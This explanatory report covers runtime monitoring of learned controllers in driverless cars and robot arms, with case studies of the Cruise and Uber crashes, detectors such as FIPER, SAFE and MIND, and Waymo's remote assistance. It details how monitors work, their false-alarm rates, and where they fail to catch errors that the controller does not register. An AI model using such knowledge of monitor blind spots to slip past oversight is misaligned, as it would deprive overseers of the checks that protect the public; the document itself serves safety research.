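The car in the earlier braking example needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If switching controllers and building brake pressure takes 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 4.5 metres, so the handover must begin while the obstacle is at least 23.25 metres away. The simple controller's guarantee therefore depends on measuring that distance accurately.

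Real fallback systems have several levels. Cruise had five degraded states for its cars, ranked by severity, according to the company's investigators. In the mildest, the car finishes its shift and then goes for service. In the third, it pulls over at the roadside. In the fourth, a secondary system slows it gradually to a stop away from intersections, and in the fifth, it stops quickly in its lane. All the stops end in a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, some other action may carry less risk.

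### Several layers in one car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these layers. Two learned models, one for a camera and one for a lidar, each produce a list of objects. A "function monitor" calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It compares the class, distance and dimensions of objects only inside this zone, because differences over distant objects would cause constant alarms. If the lists differ by more than a limit taken from a hazard analysis, the monitor flags the disagreement, and a voter should then exclude any model that the majority contradicts.

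An "anomaly monitor" checks the camera images for out-of-distribution inputs. When it finds one, the system is designed to switch to a fallback that doesn't use machine learning. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Either monitor also starts a recording for later retraining. Staff in a control centre can follow the sensor data, stop the car or drive it remotely.

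The team tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Germany. First they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no class. When the box came within the safe zone, the function monitor raised an alert and the car made an emergency stop. Then a person lay down in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped again. After the team retrained the model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alert.

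These demonstrations produced no detection times, miss rates or false alarm rates, and the team has not yet validated the switch to the fallback. The car had only two models, so it couldn't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and stopping was the only sensible response. The retraining result comes from one repeated scene, so it doesn't establish that the model will recognise people lying on other roads. The monitor also now treats such scenes as familiar, so it may no longer stop the car if the model gets one wrong.

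*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* counts the frames in which the software misses an object. In its scenario with the stopped car, a monitor that waited for the software to lose track of the car would leave only the last five frames (half a second at ten frames per second) for everything else, including braking. A monitor that counted missed frames could react up to 0.9 seconds sooner, but it would also react to brief gaps in detection that do no harm.

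### When every check passes

All these monitors compare a car's data with other data from the same car. When a learned model is wrong with high confidence, other models with similar training data may make the same mistake. Heartbeat signals then still arrive on time, the readings are plausible and the sensors agree. If the software misses a pedestrian, checks of its rules about pedestrians also pass, because they rely on the software's own detections. Nothing triggers the fallback controller, and if it did take over, it might plan its stop using the same wrong data.

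Designers can make shared mistakes less likely by combining sensors that work on different physical principles, training models on different data and keeping learned models out of the fallback system. If a shared mistake still occurs, the first sign may be physical, such as a bump or a wheel turning at the wrong speed. The Cruise car in the San Francisco crash had this kind of evidence, but its software misinterpreted it.

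### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street with nobody on board, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light changed. A pedestrian crossing against her signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

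The engineering firm Exponent used the car's data to reconstruct what followed, and Cruise published the results with parts blacked out. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 s | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her correctly. | slowing for the light |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 34.9 km/h (21.7 mph). | 28.3 km/h (17.6 mph) |
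| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 m before the point of impact. | 29.6 km/h (18.4 mph) |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. | |
| −0.25 s | It commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead. | 30.7 km/h (19.1 mph) |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her. | 29.9 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. | |
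| 1.78 s | The car stops. | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her. | up to 12.4 km/h (7.7 mph) |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion. | |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel rotations puts the car into a degraded state. | |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m (20 feet) further on. | 0 |

The software detected the collision at once but misidentified where the car had been hit. It inferred the point of impact from the object's last known position. The lidars that supplied this position could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by stopping in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

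The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop and drove on. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the collision to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is in dispute. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have prevented contact. The car issued that command about half a second later. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman points to an earlier moment, 4.8 seconds before the car hit her. The software had by then predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision,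 but it did not consider that they might collide, and the car kept accelerating. A driver who slowed down at that point would have had far more room to stop.

### Which monitor could have kept the car still?

The defect was in how the software was designed to interpret a collision. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so heartbeats and self-tests would not have helped.

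A consistency check looks more promising. A quarter of a second before impact, one part of the software commanded braking because something was directly ahead. At impact, another part placed the object at the side. A test comparing the two positions should have found the mismatch, and the car had 1.83 seconds to run it before moving off. The test could not have shown which position was wrong, but the car could have stayed where it was either way. Cruise blacked out much of the detection logic, so outsiders cannot tell how easily its engineers could have added this test.

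An even simpler rule about behaviour over time would have required the car to stay stopped after contact with anything other than a vehicle until a person cleared it to move. Cruise's collision software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so the rule would not have required the car to recognise or locate the pedestrian. Koopman similarly argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. Such a rule would block lanes more often, since a car that brushed a traffic cone would also have to wait. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many collisions partly to limit such disruption.

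An anomaly monitor like the one on the Volkswagen might have flagged the legs in the side camera footage, but no one can estimate how likely that is without knowing how often the monitor misses anomalies.

The check that did stop the car compared how far its wheels had turned. It put the car into a degraded state about four seconds after the second movement began, and the car stopped three seconds later. The check detected that the car was not moving normally, but not that a person was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

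The fallback itself caused the additional harm, because the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a risk that they could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise wrote that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

### What Cruise told its regulators

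Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and at 3:45 am an engineering director posted in the company's incident channel about the vehicle's second movement. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met officials later that day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published alongside Exponent's.

One of those meetings was a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it. The connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. An hour later it filed the written report due within a day of a crash. The report was meant to cover what happened before, during and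 after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging.

Cruise's ten-day report also left out the dragging and stated that there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel dates that report to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order* gives 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November.

| Observer | First clear information about the dragging | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
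| The car's software | None | |
| Cruise's incident team | Message on 3 October, 3:45 am | about 6 hours |
| NHTSA | Video on 3 October, 1:40 pm | about 16 hours |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Video on 19 October | 17 days |
| NHTSA, in a written crash report | Report on 3 November | 32 days |

The accounts of the other meetings conflict. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid driverless rides. According to a CPUC filing, a commission official declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had not offered her office's inquiry any video before answering its data request. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise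 had played, or tried to play, the full video for the department, but a forensic review could not establish which version Cruise had shown.

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million. They included a civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's order of September 2024. In California, Cruise had offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. The CPUC accepted a modified settlement on 20 June 2024, according to its *Monthly Activity Report* (2024), and Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the $112,500.

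Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its clients included both Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

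## Can a robot tell that its learned controller is failing?

Engineers could easily have written a rule that kept the Cruise car still after a collision, because they knew what the car should do. Rules for a robot arm that folds a rope or stacks cups are much harder to write. The arm's controller is often a neural network that learned by imitating recordings of people doing the task. Many newer arms run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into movements. A monitor for such a controller has to work without a description of the correct motion, and usually without many examples of failure.

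### What a monitor has to go on

A monitor can't treat every departure from one reference path as an error, because there is usually more than one good way to do a task. An arm that has to move three objects, for example, can start with any of them and grasp each from the side or from above. Recorded failures are also scarce, because making a robot fail on purpose can damage it or its surroundings. Some researchers alter recordings of successful runs to show a failure, according to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), but artificial failures may not resemble those that happen in use.

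Unfamiliar scenes are easier to detect, but for robot arms too they are an imperfect sign of failure. According to *EqC* (2026), runs in familiar setups often fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small errors add up, while alarms about unfamiliar but harmless scenes make people take over from robots that are working well. General-purpose controllers constantly face new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that their success rates were 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones, so an alarm on every new task would have been false 30–60% of the time.

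The controller may also continue the task as normal after a failure. In one case from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), an arm failed to grasp a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

### How FIPER works

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that needs no recorded failures. It checks whether the camera images stay unfamiliar while the controller's choice of movement stays uncertain.

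The controllers in question plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again from a new image. Each time the controller plans, FIPER does the following:

1. It measures how unfamiliar the image is by random network distillation. This method uses two neural networks, one with random weights that never change and one that has learned to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful runs. The two outputs are close on familiar images and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between them serves as the novelty score.
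2. It measures uncertainty by drawing many possible action sequences for the same image, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each moment in the sequence, it divides space into cells and counts how many samples put the gripper in each cell. If a share p of the samples falls in a cell, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the cells. The uncertainty score adds up the entropies for every moment in the sequence.
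3. It adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so that one odd image has little effect.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Both networks in the first step take the controller's compressed version of the image as input. This version tends to leave out visual details irrelevant to the task.

Entropy suits the second step better than a simple measure of spread. Suppose the arm has to go round an obstacle, and half of 32 samples pass it on the left and half on the right. The samples lie far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit, because the controller has two clear options and either would work. If the samples instead scatter evenly over eight neighbouring cells, they lie closer together, but the entropy is 3 bits.

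The sliding window collects weak evidence over time, as CUSUM does, but it drops old scores after a fixed number of steps. Römer and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One used only the latest score and flagged most successful runs as failures. The other added up scores from the whole run and detected failures late, largely because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

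### What the calibration guarantees

FIPER's thresholds come from conformal prediction, which sets a limit from past examples without assuming how their scores are distributed. In the simplest version, engineers record M successful runs and note the highest score in each. To keep false alarms to a share δ of successful runs, they sort these peaks from lowest to highest and use the one at rank

(M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

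With 50 runs and a 10% limit on the probability of a false alarm, the threshold is the 46th-lowest peak. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions below, between and above the recorded peaks. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

The number of successful runs limits how low a false alarm rate can be guaranteed. With ten runs, the highest usable threshold is the highest of the ten peaks, and a new successful run has up to a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 successful runs. Römer and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a physical robot.

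Requiring both scores to be high preserves the guarantee, because a successful run can't exceed both thresholds without exceeding each one. But the guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. Since the calibration data contains no failures, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of failures that the monitor misses, and even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

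The guarantee applies to a constant threshold and to a band that changes over the course of a run. It doesn't apply to a simpler time-varying threshold, which produced FIPER's best overall results. This threshold treats each time step separately, so a successful run has another chance to cross it at every step. With 20 independent steps and a 5% chance at each, 64% of successful runs would cross it at least once. Scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

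### Results on five tasks

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped piece into place) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To provoke failures, they altered the scenes, for example by changing the size of the blocks or the chair's starting position.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | First alarm, as share of maximum run length |
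|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

With the time-varying threshold, raising an alarm after a single high score catches every failure almost immediately, but it also flags 95% of successful runs. Because the monitor raises an alarm on nearly every run, its 100% detection rate is little evidence that it can recognise a failure.

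Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than their limits allowed. Across ten limits from 1% to 10%, which average 5.5%, FIPER flagged an average of 13% of successful runs with the constant threshold and 16% with the band. This doesn't contradict the proof, because most of the test runs used altered scenes. The researchers also trained the novelty networks on the calibration runs, which the proof doesn't strictly allow.

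FIPER's results varied widely between tasks. In the chair task, it caught every failure and raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs, but in block sorting those rates were 75% and 57%. The physical tasks had only 20 test runs each, so although FIPER caught all ten failures in the rope task, its true catch rate there could be as low as 74%. The researchers also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same five tasks, for both FIPER and its competitors, so performance on a new task could well be worse.

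### When failures are rare

More than half of the runs in the block-stacking test failed. A robot in regular use should fail far less often, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 runs and 5% of them fail:

- Of the 500 failed runs, FIPER flags 91%, or 455.
- Of the 9,500 successful runs, it flags 35%, or 3,325.

FIPER therefore raises 3,780 alarms, and only 455 of them (12%) are true. Someone who checked every alarm would find the robot doing fine about seven times out of eight. In general,

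share of alarms that are true = f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × a),

where f is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures caught and a the share of successful runs flagged. If half of all runs failed, 72% of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

If FIPER caught every failure, the share of its alarms that are true would rise only to 13%. Cutting false alarms from 35% to 3% of successful runs would raise it to 61%. With the constant threshold, 19% of alarms are true, but 205 of the 500 failures are missed. The absence of a FIPER alarm is more informative than an alarm, since only 45 of the 6,220 runs without an alarm (0.7%) fail.

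The 12% applies only if the robot encounters altered scenes as often as it did in the tests. Familiar surroundings should produce fewer false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest that users choose according to how serious each kind of mistake is. In robotic surgery, an early warning may justify many false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but a person has to check every alarm.

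### What other detectors watch

FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, monitors only the controller's input. The version they prefer learns what images from successful runs look like and scores how unusual each new image is. They tested FAIL-Detect on single-task controllers. *SAFE* adapted the method to general-purpose controllers, and the adapted version did noticeably worse on tasks outside its training.

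STAC monitors the controller's output by comparing each new plan with the previous one. The two overlap because the robot carries out only the first few actions of a plan before planning again. If the plans keep conflicting where they overlap, the robot is probably failing. But plans can also change when a controller settles on one of several good options, such as which block to pick up first. In FIPER's tests, STAC detected 52% of failures and raised no alarm in 83% of successful runs.

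STAC can't detect a robot that stalls or drifts while its plans stay consistent. The arm with the empty gripper, for example, may be following a consistent plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model, which watches video of the robot and answers questions about whether the task is progressing. STAC is the faster of the two, so it checks for erratic motion, which may cause the arm to hit something. A stalled robot can usually wait for the slower model. Together they detected over 97% of the failures in Agia's experiments.

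SAFE uses a small network to detect failures from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. Its developers noticed that this activity looked similar across different tasks when a model was failing, so they trained the network on successful and failed runs to recognise the pattern. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, one version gave a failed run a higher peak failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for chance. SAFE adds less than a millisecond of computing time, but training it requires recorded failures, and the team collected 30 for each of 13 tasks on a physical robot.

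*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks that need no failure data. One measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The other measures how much overlapping plans differ, relative to the arm's speed, because a small mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. The checks add 1–2% to the time the model takes to produce actions. Methods that draw many action samples, including FIPER's uncertainty score and STAC, were too slow to run live on the two large models in these tests.

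VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either check gives a high score, whereas FIPER requires both. Seligmann and colleagues found that the disagreement check works well when the robot moves jerkily, while the internal check is often better when the robot keeps repeating the same action. Requiring both could therefore miss either kind of failure. FIPER's poor results with an "either" rule don't settle whether requiring both is better, because they depended heavily on the type of threshold. With a constant threshold, which VLA-FAIL uses, FIPER's "either" rule flagged 57% of successful runs instead of 95%.

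VLA-FAIL's two checks can both miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. FIPER would probably miss it too, because its uncertainty score would stay low. *RAFAIL* (2026) instead monitors the relationships between objects that matter for the task. It doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so a company could in principle use it on a controller bought from someone else. A vision-language model labels successful demonstrations in advance, so this slow model doesn't have to run during the task.

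| Detector | What it watches | Needs recorded failures? |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | How unusual the images are | No |
| STAC | Whether successive plans agree | No |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions together | No |
| SAFE | Internal activity that resembles past failures | Yes |
| VLA-FAIL | Unusual internal activity or conflicting plans | No |
| RAFAIL | Relationships between objects | No |

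### How early is an alarm?

Published detection times are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. FIPER's 30% is an average over only the failures it caught. By that measure, a monitor that caught only one failure in ten, but caught it at the start of the run, would look excellent. SAFE and VLA-FAIL count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run, when the robot has clearly not finished the task. Calculated that way, FIPER's average would be about 36% (0.91 × 30% + 0.09 × 100%).

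Römer and colleagues also propose timestep-wise accuracy, a score that combines speed and accuracy. A failure caught at time t in a run of maximum length T earns 1 − t/T points, and a missed failure earns none. The score is the average of the mean points per failure and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run scores 0.5, and so does one that judges every run correctly but only at the end. FIPER scored 0.65.

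These figures measure time from the start of the run, not from the start of the failure, so they are not detection delays. An alarm 30% of the way through a run could come before the robot drops the cup or well after. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark when each failure began. They argue that the labelling takes a lot of work and that any starting point is arbitrary when a robot may try again after a mistake.

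### Inside the controller

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) does measure detection time from the start of the failure. Its monitor, MIND, reads a controller's internal activity, as SAFE does, but first breaks that activity into parts that people can interpret.

At each step, a layer of the controller's network produces long lists of numbers, and each number mixes information about many things. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns thousands of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list from a few of them. The researchers match features to facts about the scene, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature only if the matching fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and they check the names on new runs.

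MIND tracks whether each named feature is active, what fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was active in, and how often it switches on and off. The basic version computes a failure score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights derived from both successful and failed runs. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

The named features can also suggest what went wrong. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the controller may be closing the gripper too early. But these explanations often get the type of failure wrong. For OpenVLA, one of the three models in the study, MIND identified the right type in 15 of 48 cases.

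The best detection results came from tests on π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers moved and turned objects in four simulated tasks until 30% of attempts failed.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Median delay after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 99% | 3% | 10 steps |
| Same type of monitor on raw activity | 95% | 6% | 25 steps |
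| Alarm when a run outlasts 95% of successful ones | not given | not given | 158 steps |

Across the test's 77 failures and 88 successes, MIND caught about three more failures and raised about two fewer false alarms than the monitor on raw activity. Over all possible thresholds, the two monitors separated failures from successes almost equally well. MIND's shorter delay is a clearer advantage. If 5% of runs failed, 63% of MIND's alarms would be correct at these detection and false-alarm rates, compared with 12% of FIPER's. But MIND had learned from failures on the same four tasks, while FIPER needs no failures for training.

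The measured delay also depends on how a study defines the start of a failure. Ahmed and colleagues use the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful runs have reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier. If an arm misses a bowl at step 40 and never grasps it, and 90% of successful runs have grasped it by step 60, the failure begins at step 60. An alarm at step 70 then counts as 10 steps late, although it came 30 steps after the miss.

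### Results on a physical robot

The same team ran π0.5 on a physical arm in two tasks, placing a pot and its lid on a stove and stacking cups. The results were much weaker. The main version of MIND did slightly better than chance, and with so few runs, the difference could have been luck. In the stove task, the best version that the researchers had specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful runs. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. In the cup task, the best such version caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm in eight successful runs. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first; those four runs ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

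Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings. The operator stopped a failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, which protected the robot but left little failure data for training the monitor. Only 9–14% of the frames in failed runs showed the failure, compared with 64–66% in the simulated OpenVLA runs, which continued to the step limit.

The team also checked whether the small number of runs on the physical robot could explain the difference. They cut the simulated OpenVLA data to the same number of runs, and MIND still separated failures from successes well. The number of runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but physical and simulated robots differ in many other ways. Cutting off the simulated recordings two seconds after each failure began would test the team's explanation more directly.

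## Do human supervisors catch failures sooner?

The operator who stopped the physical arm quickly was watching closely and had reason to expect failures, since more than half of the test runs failed. People who supervise machines in public see far fewer failures, and many of them aren't watching. A safety driver constantly watches a test car from inside it, but a remote assistant responds when a car sends a request, and an engineer reviews recorded data afterwards.

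| Role | What draws the person's attention | What the person cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road and the car's behaviour | Anything that happens while they look away, and faults with no outward sign, such as a dead backup |
| Remote assistant | A request from the car, a collision alert or a call from a passenger | Errors that the software does not register and no passenger reports |
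| Engineer reviewing logs | A crash, a complaint, an automatic flag or a random sample | Anything the car did not record or nobody selects for review |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

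| Time before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
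| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second pause begins | |
| 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Pause ends; alert sounds | |
| 0.02 s | | Takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

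By the time the software placed the pedestrian in the car's path, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then suppressed any emergency action for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the driver got no alert when it began. At the recorded speeds, the car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres during that second.

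The safety driver was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the data show she had not used it for 19 minutes.

Earlier in the trip, the software had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At about 72 km/h (45 mph), the car needed about 22 metres to stop on that road, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If she had again needed three seconds to respond, an alert would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before impact for her to stop in time. By then, the software had classified the same person as a vehicle, an unknown object and a vehicle again. Those changes could have triggered an alert, but alerting on such changes would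 probably also have produced many false alerts.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo's emergency braking system might also have done so, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three.

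### Attention over long watches

The Tempe driver's distraction was extreme, but people who try to pay attention also miss more as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, Norman Mackworth studied it in radar operators in the 1940s, and later work found that performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off.

Rice University (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, with no need to steer, brake or accelerate. They watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or intruded into their lane, which they knew the automation could not detect, and had to tell them apart from vehicles that had stopped safely. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best about 88%, so fresh drivers who knew what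 to look for still missed roughly one hazard in eight.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), an earlier experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, found a larger decline. Drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the experiment than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

Simulator drivers face no real danger, which may make them less careful than drivers on the road. But an experiment has to include enough hazards to measure how drivers respond, while a real safety driver may see none for weeks. The Tempe driver had completed her route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. As the software improves, failures become even rarer, which makes the supervisor's job harder.

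Long periods of routine monitoring make people disengage, and they then have to make a great effort suddenly when a rare hazard appears, according to *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026). A supervisor who looks up in time still has to work out what is happening and what the car will do next. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that passive supervisors get worse at predicting an automated system's decisions, so they may struggle to find the cause of a failure or choose the right response.

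An automated system can monitor the human supervisor. The Uber car had a camera facing the driver. In the three minutes before the crash, seven of her glances at the console lasted at least three seconds, so an alarm set to go off after three seconds would have sounded seven times.

### Help on request

Waymo's driverless cars have no safety driver, and nobody watches each car remotely. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, and Waymo replied (2026) that its agents do not passively monitor vehicles. When a car sends a question, the system assigns the question to an available agent with the right certification, who answers it and then becomes available again.

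Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower because some are parked or charging, but the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and emergency services. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 by September 2026. With the same staffing, that would be about 54 vehicles per agent.

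Waymo argues that help on request scales better than constant watching. One watcher per car would require 3,000 people on duty at once. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to a post on Human Progress. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people. Waymo also reports that its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, so staff numbers don't have to grow as fast as mileage. Since each request takes only seconds, agents also avoid the long periods of uneventful monitoring that tire safety drivers.

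The published figures support the claim that people do little of the work. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, even if the agents did nothing else.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so nobody outside the companies can check, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). May Mobility argued that the numbers are not comparable between companies. Waymo argued that a raw count would mislead because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo could also publish how many requests an agent answered and how many of those answers were wrong.

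Reported response times are similarly vague. Waymo says its agents answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The signal delay is much shorter, with a one-way median of 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. Among the companies that gave average delays, the senator's office found a range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. No federal standard sets a limit.

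The time a remote agent takes to answer matters more than the signal delay. A car at 15 metres per second travels about 4 metres during a 250-millisecond signal delay, but 75 metres if the agent takes five seconds to answer. Waymo therefore does not intend requests to remote agents as a way to avoid collisions, which the car has to do itself.

A car also doesn't request help with an error that its software hasn't detected. The Tempe car probably wouldn't have requested help before the crash, because its software usually predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path. Tesla also lets riders call remote staff, so passengers can report some errors that the software misses, but no one can do this when the car is empty.

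### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan, and another driver passed before the agent wrongly answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

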